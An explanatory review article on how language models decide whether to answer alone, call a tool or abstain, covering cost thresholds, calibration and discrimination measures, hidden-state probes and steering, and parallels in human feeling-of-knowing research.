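# How language models decide to seek outside help: familiarity signals and their calibration

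## The decision to seek help and how to measure it

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer many questions from stored knowledge, which is whatever its trained weights let it produce without outside material. Developers also connect models to tools such as search engines and calculators, and a model with tools must choose at every request whether to answer alone or get help. Researchers study what that choice depends on and how well it matches what the model can do. Psychologists have long studied a similar choice in people, who decide within moments whether to recall an answer or work it out.

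Suppose a user asks an assistant with a search tool whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers, an example from *Position* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The assistant can answer from stored knowledge, search the web, call another tool such as a music database, or ask the user which Thomas they mean. It can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Both were opera composers, and a capable model can say so without help, so a search would only add delay and expense. If Thomas were replaced by a composer about whom almost nothing has been written, a model that answered without help would be guessing.

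### What the choice might rest on

One candidate is cue familiarity, which is how well known the words and names in the question are, whether or not the answer is also well known. Verdi's name appears in an enormous amount of text, and a model might answer without help for that reason alone. Another candidate is accessibility, the amount of related material, right or wrong, that comes up when the model looks for an answer. *Rigoletto* and *Aida* count towards it, and so does an opera that the model wrongly credits to Thomas. A model might instead assess itself deliberately, reasoning that the question concerns well-documented musical history and that it usually gets such questions right.

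The choice to call a tool may also have little to do with the question. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found a tool-call default, a tendency to call that the prompt itself creates, in the small open model Qwen3-8B. The prompts contained role instructions, a description of the tool and a template for the call format, followed by a coding task. When the request was worded neutrally, the model opened with a tool call with an average probability of 0.85. Verbs such as "discuss" cut that to 0.004. Calls nearly vanished when the researchers removed the format template, and with the template alone the model called the tool under almost any wording. Empty turns and unrelated questions triggered no calls, so the default needs a task. However, the model was choosing between running code and talking about it, so the results don't show how strong the default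 is when the choice depends on whether the model knows the answer.

Controlled changes to the prompt can separate these explanations. A question about the name of Verdi's landlord in 1850 pairs a famous cue with an obscure answer, so a model that relies on cue familiarity will tend to answer it without searching. Such a model should also search less for an unknown composer whose name was repeated earlier in the conversation without any facts. If accessibility matters, adding a few related but useless facts should make the model more willing to answer without making it more likely to be right. A model that assesses its own limits should search more when told that the event in question happened after its training. Researchers can test for a tool-call default by keeping the question the same and changing the template or the tool description.

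Ordinary test questions are poorly suited to showing which signal a model uses when it decides whether to search. Models have learned the most about famous people, so familiarity, the amount of material a model can recall and the accuracy of its answers all rise together. A model that searches less for famous names could be relying on any of the three.

### When help is worth its price

Whether a given choice is a good one depends on the stakes. Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong one cost L, and let abstaining score 0. The model alone is right with probability p. Help costs c in the same units and leads to a right answer with probability r. The expected values are then:

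- answering alone: p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L
- seeking help: r(1 + L) − L − c
- abstaining: 0

From the first two lines, seeking help beats answering when p is below r − c/(1 + L). If no help is available, abstaining beats answering when p is below L/(1 + L).

If r = 0.9, L = 3 and c = 0.4, the threshold for seeking help is 0.9 − 0.4/4 = 0.8, and the threshold for abstaining is 3/4 = 0.75. When a model has a 95% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.8 and searching has 0.2, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score for answering falls to −0.6, while searching stays at 0.2. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should never abstain while the tool is available. If c, the penalty for seeking help, rises to 0.7, the expected score for searching drops to −0.1, and abstaining becomes the best option at every p below 0.75. This penalty can include much more than a search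 fee, such as the interruption when the helper is a busy person.

Higher stakes favour searching only up to a point. With L = 0, the model should search when its own chance of being right is below 0.5, and with L = 3, when it is below 0.8. With L = 9, a tool that fails one time in ten is too risky to use (its value is −0.4), so the model should abstain whenever its own chance is below 0.9. The formula slightly undervalues help because it leaves out the model's option to abstain after reading poor search results.

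Statisticians call the abstention half of this rule Chow's rule, after work published in 1970. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats it as a special case of handing a question to a second model, where the second model is always right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives the version with no cost, in which the model hands over a question exactly when the helper is at least as likely to be right. In that paper, r can also change over time, as it would for a search engine whose index goes stale.

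Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the same threshold to explain why models guess. Most benchmarks score both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so L is 0 and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and note that a penalty of 3 creates the same incentive as 75% credit for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies the rule on another scale, where a threshold of 0.85 means that a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Its caveat is that such scoring provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model's estimate of p is accurate.

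A model doesn't know r either. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran each question without a tool, with a required tool, and with the model free to choose. In one task, they had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, describe 500 entities that came up in real chat logs. Searching improved 44% of the 350 answers that were weak or middling on factual accuracy without it, but worsened 32% of the 150 that were already good. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the task without search and 0.86 with required search. Picking the better option for each question in hindsight gave 0.94, with searches on only 39% of questions. Some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is probably luck that no rule could predict in advance. Still, r clearly varies from question to question, so treating it as a constant 0.9 is a simplification.

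### Which questions need a tool

Wang and colleagues argue that a model should call an external tool only when it cannot reliably complete the task by reasoning over what it already has. This principle is stricter than the cost rule. The tasks a model can do alone are a subset of those it can do with tools, and the edge of that subset is the model's knowledge boundary. Nobody can observe this boundary directly, so the model has to estimate its chance of succeeding alone and call a tool when the estimate falls below some threshold α.

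This formally resembles the cost rule, with α in place of r − c/(1 + L), but Wang and colleagues expressly deny that its purpose is to save money or time. In their view, every task requires a minimum of "epistemic effort", the informational work of resolving what is uncertain, and a tool only moves that work elsewhere. They argue that a model that keeps delegating tasks it could have done alone will never get better at them.

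The two rules conflict when help is easy to get and very reliable. With r = 0.99, c = 0.01 and L = 3, the cost rule has a model search whenever its own chance of being right is below 0.9875. A model that is right 95% of the time should therefore search, although most people would say it can do the task reliably by itself. The argument about lost learning is strong for a model that keeps training on its own runs, but much weaker for a deployed model with fixed weights, which learns nothing lasting from answering alone. So the cost rule seems the better guide for a single request, and the principle of necessity is more persuasive as advice about training. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) calls the two ways of breaking the principle "tool bypass" and "over-delegation", and objects that Wang and colleagues offer no way to correct either.

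The part of their argument that holds up under both rules is that the need for a tool depends on the model. Earlier benchmarks often gave each question a single label for all models, assigned by human annotators or a strong model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured tool necessity separately for each model in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They ran every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in the output, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for about 14% and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for about 52%.

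Counting a question as needing a tool after one failure in ten runs is a demanding standard. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, probability of getting it right in all ten runs, so the question would count as needing a tool about 40% of the time. Under the cost rule with a threshold of 0.8, the same model should answer it alone. More runs make the standard stricter. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, going from five runs to fifteen raised the average share of tool-necessary questions from 22.5% to 31.4%. The measured mismatch between need and behaviour, which reached 54% for one model on arithmetic, depends partly on the choice of standard.

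### Calibration, discrimination and threshold

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model would get 40 wrong without help, and it seeks help on 30 of those. It would get the other 60 right, but it seeks help on 15 of them. The model makes 10 missed calls (answering alone when it needed help) and 15 needless calls (seeking help when it did not), a total mismatch of 25%.

Very different assistants can get that figure. In the table below, assistant A is the one just described. Assistants B and C can both rank the questions perfectly by need, but B searches on the top 65 and C on only the top 15. The last column uses the losses from the worked example. A missed call gives −3 instead of an expected 0.2, a loss of 3.2, and a needless call gives 0.2 instead of a certain 1, a loss of 0.8.

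| Assistant | Missed calls | Needless calls | Total mismatch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor ranking | 10 | 15 | 25% | 44 |
| B: perfect ranking, searches too often | 0 | 25 | 25% | 20 |
| C: perfect ranking, searches too rarely | 25 | 0 | 25% | 80 |

B and C have a bad threshold, and moving it so that each model searches exactly 40 times would remove all their errors. A's problem is discrimination, which is how well a score separates the questions a model can answer from those it cannot. Suppose A's score for needing help takes only two values, high for the 45 questions it searched and low for the other 55. Then no threshold gives fewer than its current 25 errors, since always searching gives 60 and never searching gives 40.

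The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question that needs help has a higher score than a randomly chosen question that does not, with ties counting half. For A, this is 0.75 × 0.75 + ½(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.75. For B and C it is 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025 preprint) illustrates it with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted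 by bin size.

Assistant A would get 45 of its 55 low-need questions right alone (82%) and 15 of its 45 high-need ones (33%). If it reports confidence of 82% and 33% for these two groups, its ECE is zero, and the threshold of 0.8 yields exactly the decisions in the table. If it reports 95% and 85% instead, ECE rises to about 0.3. AUROC is still 0.75 because the order of the questions hasn't changed, but both figures now exceed 0.8, so A never searches and misses all 40 calls. Good calibration doesn't guarantee usefulness either. A model that reports 60% for all 100 questions has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish between them.

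The two properties can also change separately in real models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) followed four families of small open models through preference training, the stage that tunes a model towards answers people prefer. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. After Moon rescaled each model's confidence with a single fitted number, AUROC differed by at most 0.016 between the stages, which suggests that the training had mostly stretched the confidence scale.

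Researchers can estimate the threshold a model applies by plotting its choices against its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemma 27B tends to switch to abstaining when its confidence falls below 38.6%. By the formula L/(1 + L), that threshold suits a user for whom a wrong answer does only about 0.63 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The abstention rate alone is a poor guide to the threshold. In Moon's tests, with a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

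### Reading and changing a model's internal signals

A model's behaviour doesn't show the signal behind its choice, so researchers also look at hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in such a list by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights so that the total is high for questions that need a tool and low for the rest, then test the probe on new questions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that such a probe can detect whether a tool is needed from the hidden states of models that nevertheless call tools indiscriminately. "Know" in the title means that the hidden states contain this information. The layers that produce the next word may not use it, and the probe may instead be detecting something that correlates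 with needing a tool, such as the length of a sum. The latter possibility is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the need for a tool was easier to detect in arithmetic, where harder problems tend to look harder, than in TruthfulQA.

Steering tests whether a signal affects behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the model's hidden states as it runs. Gong and colleagues used the average difference between hidden states on prompts with verbs like "write" and those with verbs like "discuss". Adding this direction made the model call a tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped the calls on every "write" prompt. In further tests with search, database and email tools, a random direction of the same size changed no decisions. This is good evidence that the direction controls whether the model calls a tool, but it doesn't show whether the direction carries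 any information about what the model can answer.

Cheng and colleagues likewise flipped most wrong choices by steering along the direction that predicts a tool call. They did not steer along the direction that predicts need because, they reasoned, no visible output faithfully shows a model's internal view of its own limits. They accept that their evidence about need is therefore correlational. However, steering along the need direction and counting the tool calls would test whether the calls depend on it.

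## How people judge whether they know before they try to remember

The feeling of knowing is a person's judgement, made before they produce an answer, that they can produce or recognise it. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1960s. In the early experiments, people made this judgement after trying and failing to remember something. In later ones, they made it in under a second, before they had time to recall the answer, so these experiments came closer to studying how people decide whether to search memory at all.

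### Predicting what one will recognise

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, ran two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, using a method that became standard. Participants first tried to recall the answer to a question. If they couldn't, they judged whether they would recognise it. They then took a multiple-choice test. Their judgements were fairly accurate, in that they tended to recognise the answers they had felt they knew and to miss the others.

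Hart proposed that people have a memory monitor, which detects whether an item is stored even when retrieval fails. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this idea to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. Hart thought that such a monitor would be useful because memory is fallible. People could use it to decide when to stop searching and get the information elsewhere, and to avoid relearning what they already knew.

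The recognition test is a noisy check on the feeling, because people can pass it by luck. Suppose someone fails to recall 100 answers and feels that they know 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 and only 10 of the other 50 are in memory, the true rates are 60% and 20%. On a test with four options, lucky guesses add about 5 correct answers to the first group and 10 to the second, raising the recognition rates to 70% and 40%. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, therefore added tests of how well the feeling predicts relearning an answer and identifying it from a brief display.

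Koriat's more basic objection is that participants are asked for a judgement only on answers the experimenter knows are wrong. For example, when asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain, a participant who says "Andorra" moves on to the next question, while one who says "Liechtenstein" has to rate their feeling of knowing. Participants can infer from the request that their answer was wrong. The method also leaves out correct answers, although a full account of self-knowledge has to explain how people recognise those too.

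### Choosing within 850 milliseconds

A judgement made after recall fails cannot guide the decision to attempt recall. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) asked for the judgement first. Participants practised two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Each time a problem appeared, they had to choose quickly whether to retrieve the answer from memory or compute it.

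*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the timing of this procedure and reports a new experiment that used it. Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and computing it. If they chose to retrieve, they had 1.4 seconds to start answering, which was enough time to recall an answer but not to work one out. If they chose to compute, they had 20 seconds and could use pencil and paper. All the problems were new at the start, so participants had to compute at first. Some problems came up much more often than others, and participants gradually learned the answers to those.

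The first deadline was short so that people had to choose before they could retrieve anything. In the new experiment, they took a little over 0.6 seconds on average to choose and about 1.4 seconds to give a correct answer from memory. Reder had earlier found that people took as long to answer a question directly as to choose a strategy first and then answer. This suggests that the choice is a normal part of answering rather than a step the experiment added.

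People were good at choosing when to retrieve an answer from memory. Schunn and colleagues measured their accuracy with gamma, which compares pairs of problems, one that the person could answer from memory in time and one that they couldn't. Gamma uses only the pairs in which the person chose "retrieve" for exactly one problem. If that was the problem they could answer in a fraction q of these pairs, gamma is 2q − 1. For multiplication, gamma was 0.82, so q was 0.91. AUROC also includes pairs in which the person made the same choice for both problems and counts them as half right, so gamma tends to make people look more accurate than AUROC does.

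A correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct computation earned 5. Participants got about 90% of computations right, so computing earned about 4.5 points on average, and retrieving had a higher expected score whenever its chance of success was above 9%. They chose to retrieve on about 36% of trials and were right on about two-thirds of those. This suggests that they were too cautious about retrieving, given the payoffs, although their success rate on those trials doesn't show how likely they were to succeed on the rest.

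None of this shows what the quick choice depends on, because the problems people had seen most often were also the ones whose answers they had learned. Reder and Ritter separated exposure to a problem from knowledge of its answer by switching the operator on practised problems. For example, someone who had learned the answer to 23 × 27 might be shown 23 # 27, where # is an invented operator. The answer to 23 # 27 is the last two digits of (2 + 2) × (3 + 7) × 3 = 120, which are 20, so knowing 23 × 27 didn't help. Yet people were just as likely to choose "retrieve" for switched problems as for the ones they had practised. How often they had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choices better than whether they knew its answer.

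The result suggests that people rely on cue familiarity, since the numbers in a switched problem are familiar but its answer is unknown. Reder had found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions. Participants judged how common various words were, and some of these words later appeared in questions. They felt more often that they could answer those questions, but they recalled no more of the answers. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews experiments in which researchers made unanswerable questions more familiar. People then took longer to say "I don't know" and more often claimed wrongly that they knew the answer.

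### An early glimpse of the wrong answer

Participants might still have chosen "retrieve" because they were starting to recall an answer. Someone who saw 23 # 27 could have mistaken it for 23 × 27 and begun to recall the practised answer to that problem. The switched problems rule out early recall of the correct answer, but they leave this possibility open.

Schunn and colleagues tested this by making problems familiar while giving people little chance to learn the answers. They recruited 25 participants and analysed data from 20, excluding four who almost never chose "retrieve" and one who didn't finish. A quarter of the 252 trials used special problems. Participants made the usual choice each time, but about five of every seven times a special problem appeared, the screen then went blank and the next trial began, so they neither gave nor saw an answer. They had to answer the other two times,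 so that they wouldn't come to assume these problems never needed an answer.

The more total time participants had spent on a problem, the more willing they were to choose "retrieve", and this effect was equally strong for ordinary problems and for the special problems, which had rarely been answered. Participants knew 9.6% of the answers to the special problems, against 25.9% for ordinary ones, so they should rarely have chosen "retrieve" for the special problems if they chose it because they glimpsed an answer. Within the special problems, each extra showing raised the odds of choosing "retrieve" by about 14% (a regression coefficient of 0.128), while each extra attempt to answer lowered the odds by about 25% (−0.281). Under the early-glimpse account, extra attempts should raise the odds.

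People did have to answer the special problems sometimes, about eight times for a problem shown 28 times. If each showing had strengthened a half-formed answer, extra showings alone should have made people answer faster, but they did not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the quick choice can depend on the question alone, at least when people have less than a second to decide about arithmetic.

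A second experiment tested whether the effect lasts overnight. The analysis included 25 of the 29 participants. They practised 16 problems on the first day and 16 new ones 24 hours later. Mixed in with the new problems were switched versions of problems from both days. Participants chose "retrieve" as often for the same-day switched problems as for practised ones, although they knew the answers to only 3.1% of the switched problems, compared with 35.6% of the practised ones.

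The evidence for an effect after 24 hours is weaker. People chose "retrieve" somewhat more often for switched versions of the problems they had seen most the day before, but the difference was not significant. It came close to significance (p < 0.06) after the researchers removed seven people who chose "retrieve" almost never or very often. The researchers put more weight on a correlation of 0.71 between how often people chose "retrieve" for a problem on the first day and for its switched version on the second. But that correlation seems to pool people with very different habits, and someone who chooses "retrieve" often on both days will raise it whether or not they remember any particular problem.

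*Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), by Jacoby, Kelley and colleagues, provides better evidence that familiarity lasts overnight. People read a list of names that belonged to nobody famous. When they judged the names' fame immediately, they could remember that the names came from the list and dismiss them. A day later, the names still felt familiar but people had forgotten that they came from the list, so they were more likely to call these names famous than equally obscure new ones.

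### Spreading activation

Several theories assume that people try to retrieve an answer without first judging whether they know it. In some, people always try retrieval first and compute the answer if that fails. In others, they start both at once and use whichever finishes first. A quick judgement beforehand might therefore seem wasteful. Schunn and colleagues address this concern with a computer model called source of activation confusion (SAC), in which the feeling of knowing comes from reading the question and needs no separate check.

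The model represents memory as a network of nodes. There is a node for each number, one for each operator and one for each whole problem, and links run from a problem's parts to the problem and from there to its answer. The quick judgement depends only on how active the problem's node becomes. Five equations govern the process:

- A node's long-term strength is B = c Σ tᵢ^(−d), where tᵢ is the number of trials since its i-th showing, c = 5 and d = 0.175. Strength grows with practice and fades quickly at first, then slowly.
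- A link's strength is S = Σ tᵢ^(−0.12), where the sum runs over the occasions on which its two nodes appeared together.
- When a problem appears, each of its parts gets an activation of 50 and divides it among its links in proportion to their strength. A problem node therefore gains ΔA = Σ Aₛ × (Sₛ / total strength of all links from s), summed over the parts s that link to it.
- After each trial, a node's temporary activation A falls back towards its long-term strength by 0.8(A − B).
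- The probability of choosing "retrieve" is N[(A − T)/σ], where A is the activation of the most active problem node, T is the person's threshold, σ = 45, and N is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of that value.

Suppose a person has seen 23 × 27 twenty times, at intervals of ten trials, most recently ten trials ago. The first equation gives the problem's node a strength of about 47. If 23 and 27 each belong to one other problem, × belongs to eight problems, and all the links are equally strong, then when 23 × 27 appears again, each number sends the node half of its activation (25) and the operator sends an eighth (about 6). The total is 47 + 25 + 25 + 6 = 103. With a threshold of 115, close to the average that Schunn and colleagues fitted in their first experiment, the probability of choosing "retrieve" is about 40%.

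Now the person sees 23 # 27 for the first time. This problem has no node of its own, so the most active node is still 23 × 27, which gets 25 from each number and nothing from the operator. That node's activation is 97, and the probability of choosing "retrieve" falls only to about 34%. Operators matter little because each one spreads its activation over many problems. If the person instead sees a multiplication problem with two new numbers, only × adds activation to the nodes of old problems. If the strongest of those nodes also has a strength of 47, the probability is about 9%.

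The SAC model accounted for 85% of the variation in individual choices in Reder and Ritter's second experiment. Much of this came from fitting a separate threshold to each person, because the model still accounted for 54% when the researchers shuffled its predictions across trials. A rival model, in which people choose "retrieve" more often as the session goes on, accounted for 71% but could not explain the errors on switched problems. When the researchers refitted only the personal settings and kept the general ones, SAC explained 69% of the variation in the new experiment and 49% for the special problems alone. So the model captures something about the problems, but people's general readiness to retrieve explains a large part of their choices.

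### A brain signal at 200 milliseconds

Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the arithmetic task while recording event-related potentials, which are average changes in scalp voltage after a stimulus appears. They tested 35 people but compared retrieval with computation in only 19, because nine never made a correct, on-time retrieval and technical problems ruled out the other seven.

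Two brain signals were larger when people went on to retrieve an answer correctly than when they chose to compute the answer to a problem they had seen about as often. The first occurred over the front of the head 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, and the second occurred at 300 to 550 milliseconds. Both were also larger the more often the person had seen the problem. Paynter and colleagues suggest that the first reflects how easily the brain processes the problem visually. They link the second to the activation of a stored problem, as in the SAC model.

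The timing of the signals fits a judgement made before retrieval, but their size fits cue familiarity less well. If familiarity alone leads people to choose "retrieve", the signals should be larger whenever they choose it, even when they then fail. But the signals looked the same for failed retrievals as for computations. Paynter and colleagues conclude that the signals predicted success better than people's own choices did. It's also possible that the signals partly reflect access to the answer, which Schunn and colleagues had argued against. The data can't settle this, because there were only about five failed retrievals per person and they came from less familiar problems than the successful ones.

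The nine people who never retrieved an answer in time showed little or no growth in either signal as problems became familiar. Schunn and colleagues had attributed such behaviour to a deliberate rule never to retrieve, while Paynter and colleagues think these people lacked the signal that starts a search. The recordings are consistent with the second explanation but can't show whether the weak signals came before the decision to compute, because people who had decided to compute everything might also have paid less attention to whether a problem was familiar.

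### What comes to mind during the search

Koriat doubts that people have any direct way to check what is in their memory. In Koriat's accessibility account, people start searching for the answer and use whatever comes to mind, such as a first letter, a related fact or a wrong candidate, to judge whether they know it. They can't tell at this stage which fragments are correct, so all of them strengthen the feeling of knowing.

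In one of Koriat's experiments, people learned nonsense strings of letters, later tried to recall them, and rated their chance of recognising the correct string among others. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that the ratings rose with both the number of correct letters and the number of wrong letters people recalled. The ratings predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.55, while the total number of letters recalled, right or wrong, predicted it with a gamma of 0.58. An observer who only counted letters would therefore have predicted recognition about as well as the participants did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have an internal monitor that detects the stored answer.

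The account also explains why the feeling is usually right. What comes to mind is more often correct than not, so people who can bring a lot to mind usually know the answer. The feeling should then be wrong when a question brings mostly wrong material to mind. Koriat asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. Nobody gave the right answer, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states in all. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% recognised it. When another group was asked about the College of William and Mary, nobody named a state, and people rightly felt that they didn't know.

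The two accounts once looked like rivals. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found that making the cue more familiar raised the feeling of knowing, while making the answer easier to retrieve generally did not. This is evidence against the idea that the feeling comes from detecting the correct answer in memory. It is weaker evidence against the accessibility account, in which whatever comes to mind contributes to the feeling, whether it is right or wrong.

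Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that both matter, with familiarity acting first. If the question seems familiar enough, the person starts a deliberate search, and the amount of material it brings up then raises or lowers the feeling. If the question seems unfamiliar, they hardly search, so the amount they could have found makes little difference. On this view, Yale is famous enough to start a search through the states, but William and Mary is not.

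The researchers wrote questions in sets of four to vary the familiarity of the subject separately from the number of possible answers people could think of. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then asked the same about an obscure ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. *Swan Lake* is the more familiar subject, and people can think of more composers than choreographers. In a preliminary study, students rated the familiar subjects at 9.0 out of 10 on average and the unfamiliar ones at 2.8. In 40 seconds, they listed about seven members of the large categories, such as composers, and two of the small ones, such as choreographers. All the questions were hard, so that differences in knowledge would explain as little of the results as possible.

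In the first experiment, 40 students tried to answer the questions and rated their chance of recognising each answer among four options. Ratings averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones, and 45% for large categories and 38% for small ones. Category size affected ratings much more when the subject was familiar, as the two-stage account predicts. The same pattern appeared in eight sets of questions that nobody had answered correctly, so partial memories of the right answers are unlikely to explain it. On the recognition test, the students scored 27.6%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so their higher ratings for some questions reflected almost no difference in what they knew.

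The next two experiments tested the timing. Participants predicted, yes or no, whether they could pick the right answer to a question from two options. One group made the prediction as soon as they had read the question, and another had to wait ten seconds. A third group, in a follow-up experiment, was under extra pressure to respond quickly. The table shows how often each group said yes.

| Group | Average response time | Familiar / unfamiliar subject | Large / small category |
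|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pressure (20 people) | 1.7 s | 68% / 35% | 55% / 48% |
| Immediate (30 people) | 2.2 s | 60% / 22% | 48% / 35% |
| Delayed (30 people) | after 10 s | 70% / 28% | 57% / 40% |

Familiarity had a large effect at every speed, which supports the first stage. The evidence for the second stage is weaker. Category size should have had little effect on quick answers, but its effect was significant in both fast groups. That effect grew from about 8 percentage points to 17 as people took longer, but the effects of the two factors did not differ reliably between the immediate and delayed groups. Response times offer some support for two separate processes, because in the immediate group a familiar subject made people quicker to say yes, while a large category made them slower to say no.

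Koriat and Levy-Sadot respond by distinguishing two kinds of accessibility. Reading a question automatically brings up vague associations, which can affect the judgement at once, and a deliberate search then produces definite candidates. The distinction is plausible, but they added it after seeing the results, and their experiments did not vary the two kinds separately. They also cite a tip-of-the-tongue study that found the opposite interaction, in which accessibility mattered only when familiarity was low, and they have no explanation for it.

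The arithmetic and general-knowledge results are easier to reconcile. Participants in the arithmetic experiments chose in about 0.6 seconds, and the problems had few associations apart from the practice session. Participants answering Koriat and Levy-Sadot's general-knowledge questions took about two seconds, including reading time, and most had heard of *Swan Lake* long before the experiment. There is good evidence that people relied on familiarity alone for the arithmetic problems. With ordinary questions, even a quick judgement seems to draw on both familiarity and associated material, and neither guarantees that the person knows the answer.

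### When help comes from outside

People can retrieve or compute an answer themselves, even if computing takes pencil and paper, but looking something up also depends on what help is available and how much time and effort it takes. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported that hard trivia questions made people think of computers, as if they were already preparing to search. The evidence was that computer-related words slowed people down when they had to name the colour of the print. In 2018, a large project to repeat social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to reproduce this result, so it is weak evidence for an automatic urge to look things up.

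Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015) tested whether internet access changes what people say they know. Participants said whether they knew the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is. TheJournal.ie (2016) reports that they had internet access for half of the study, and during that half they had to look up any answer they said they didn't know. Fortune (2015) reports about 100 participants, and both outlets report that people were about 5% more likely to say "I don't know" when they had access. In some conditions they also felt that they knew less.

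The design makes it hard to say what changed. Saying "I don't know" was an admission of ignorance in both conditions, but with internet access it was also the way to get the answer. Someone who was 90% sure might reasonably say "I don't know" to check, as the cost rule recommends when a search is reliable enough and takes little enough time and effort. The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* raises a similar possibility, that people wanted to confirm an answer or satisfy their curiosity. The lower feeling of knowing suggests that something besides the threshold may have changed, but 5% is a small effect for either explanation.

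*Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (Desender, Boldt and Yeung, 2018) tested whether confidence affects information seeking when accuracy is held constant. Participants made visual judgements from evidence that was either weak or inconsistent, with the two conditions matched so that people were right equally often. When the evidence was inconsistent, they felt less confident and asked for more information before deciding. The first test had 20 participants, and a preregistered repeat with 50 gave the same result. Because accuracy was matched, this is stronger evidence than a simple correlation between confidence and information seeking. The task tested perception rather than memory, so the results don't show whether cue familiarity would have the same effect on a decision to search the web.

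People with too little confidence in their memory can rely too much on help. In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) gave people a memory task in which they could earn the full reward for each item they remembered unaided, or a smaller one for each item they remembered with reminders. This let the researchers calculate which option would earn each person more. People chose reminders more often than was best for them, even when they were paid for choosing well. Those who most underestimated their memory tended to have the largest bias toward reminders. Low confidence did not explain all of the bias, but advice about which option would earn more removed it.

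Getting help can change how people judge their own knowledge afterwards. WVTF's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015) describes research by Matthew Fisher, then a doctoral student at Yale, with hundreds of participants. Fisher asked them questions such as how a zip works and let half of them use the internet. Those who had searched then overestimated their own knowledge. Fisher suggests that people mistake information stored elsewhere for information in their own heads. If so, someone who has just found several answers online may be too ready to answer the next question without looking it up.

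## Familiarity signals inside language models

With people, researchers could separate familiarity from knowledge only by changing the questions and watching what people chose. With a language model, they can also read and alter the hidden states it computes while processing a name, before it starts to answer. Researchers have found some hidden-state signals that respond to whether the model recognises a name, and others that predict whether its answer will be right. Showing that a signal reflects access to a particular answer is much harder, because a familiar question or an easy topic could produce the same signal.

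### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a recognition signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They prompted the models to complete facts from Wikidata about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. The label describes how the model did on several facts about an entity, not whether it has stored the particular fact needed to answer a later question. The researchers accept that some labels are wrong, since a model can get an attribute right by chance or fail on the few attributes they checked.

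They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. A hidden state x is approximately b + Σ aⱼdⱼ, where b is a constant, the dⱼ are fixed directions, and aⱼ is how active direction j is on this token. Most of the aⱼ are zero, and because of this sparsity each direction often corresponds to something a person can identify. Researchers call such directions features.

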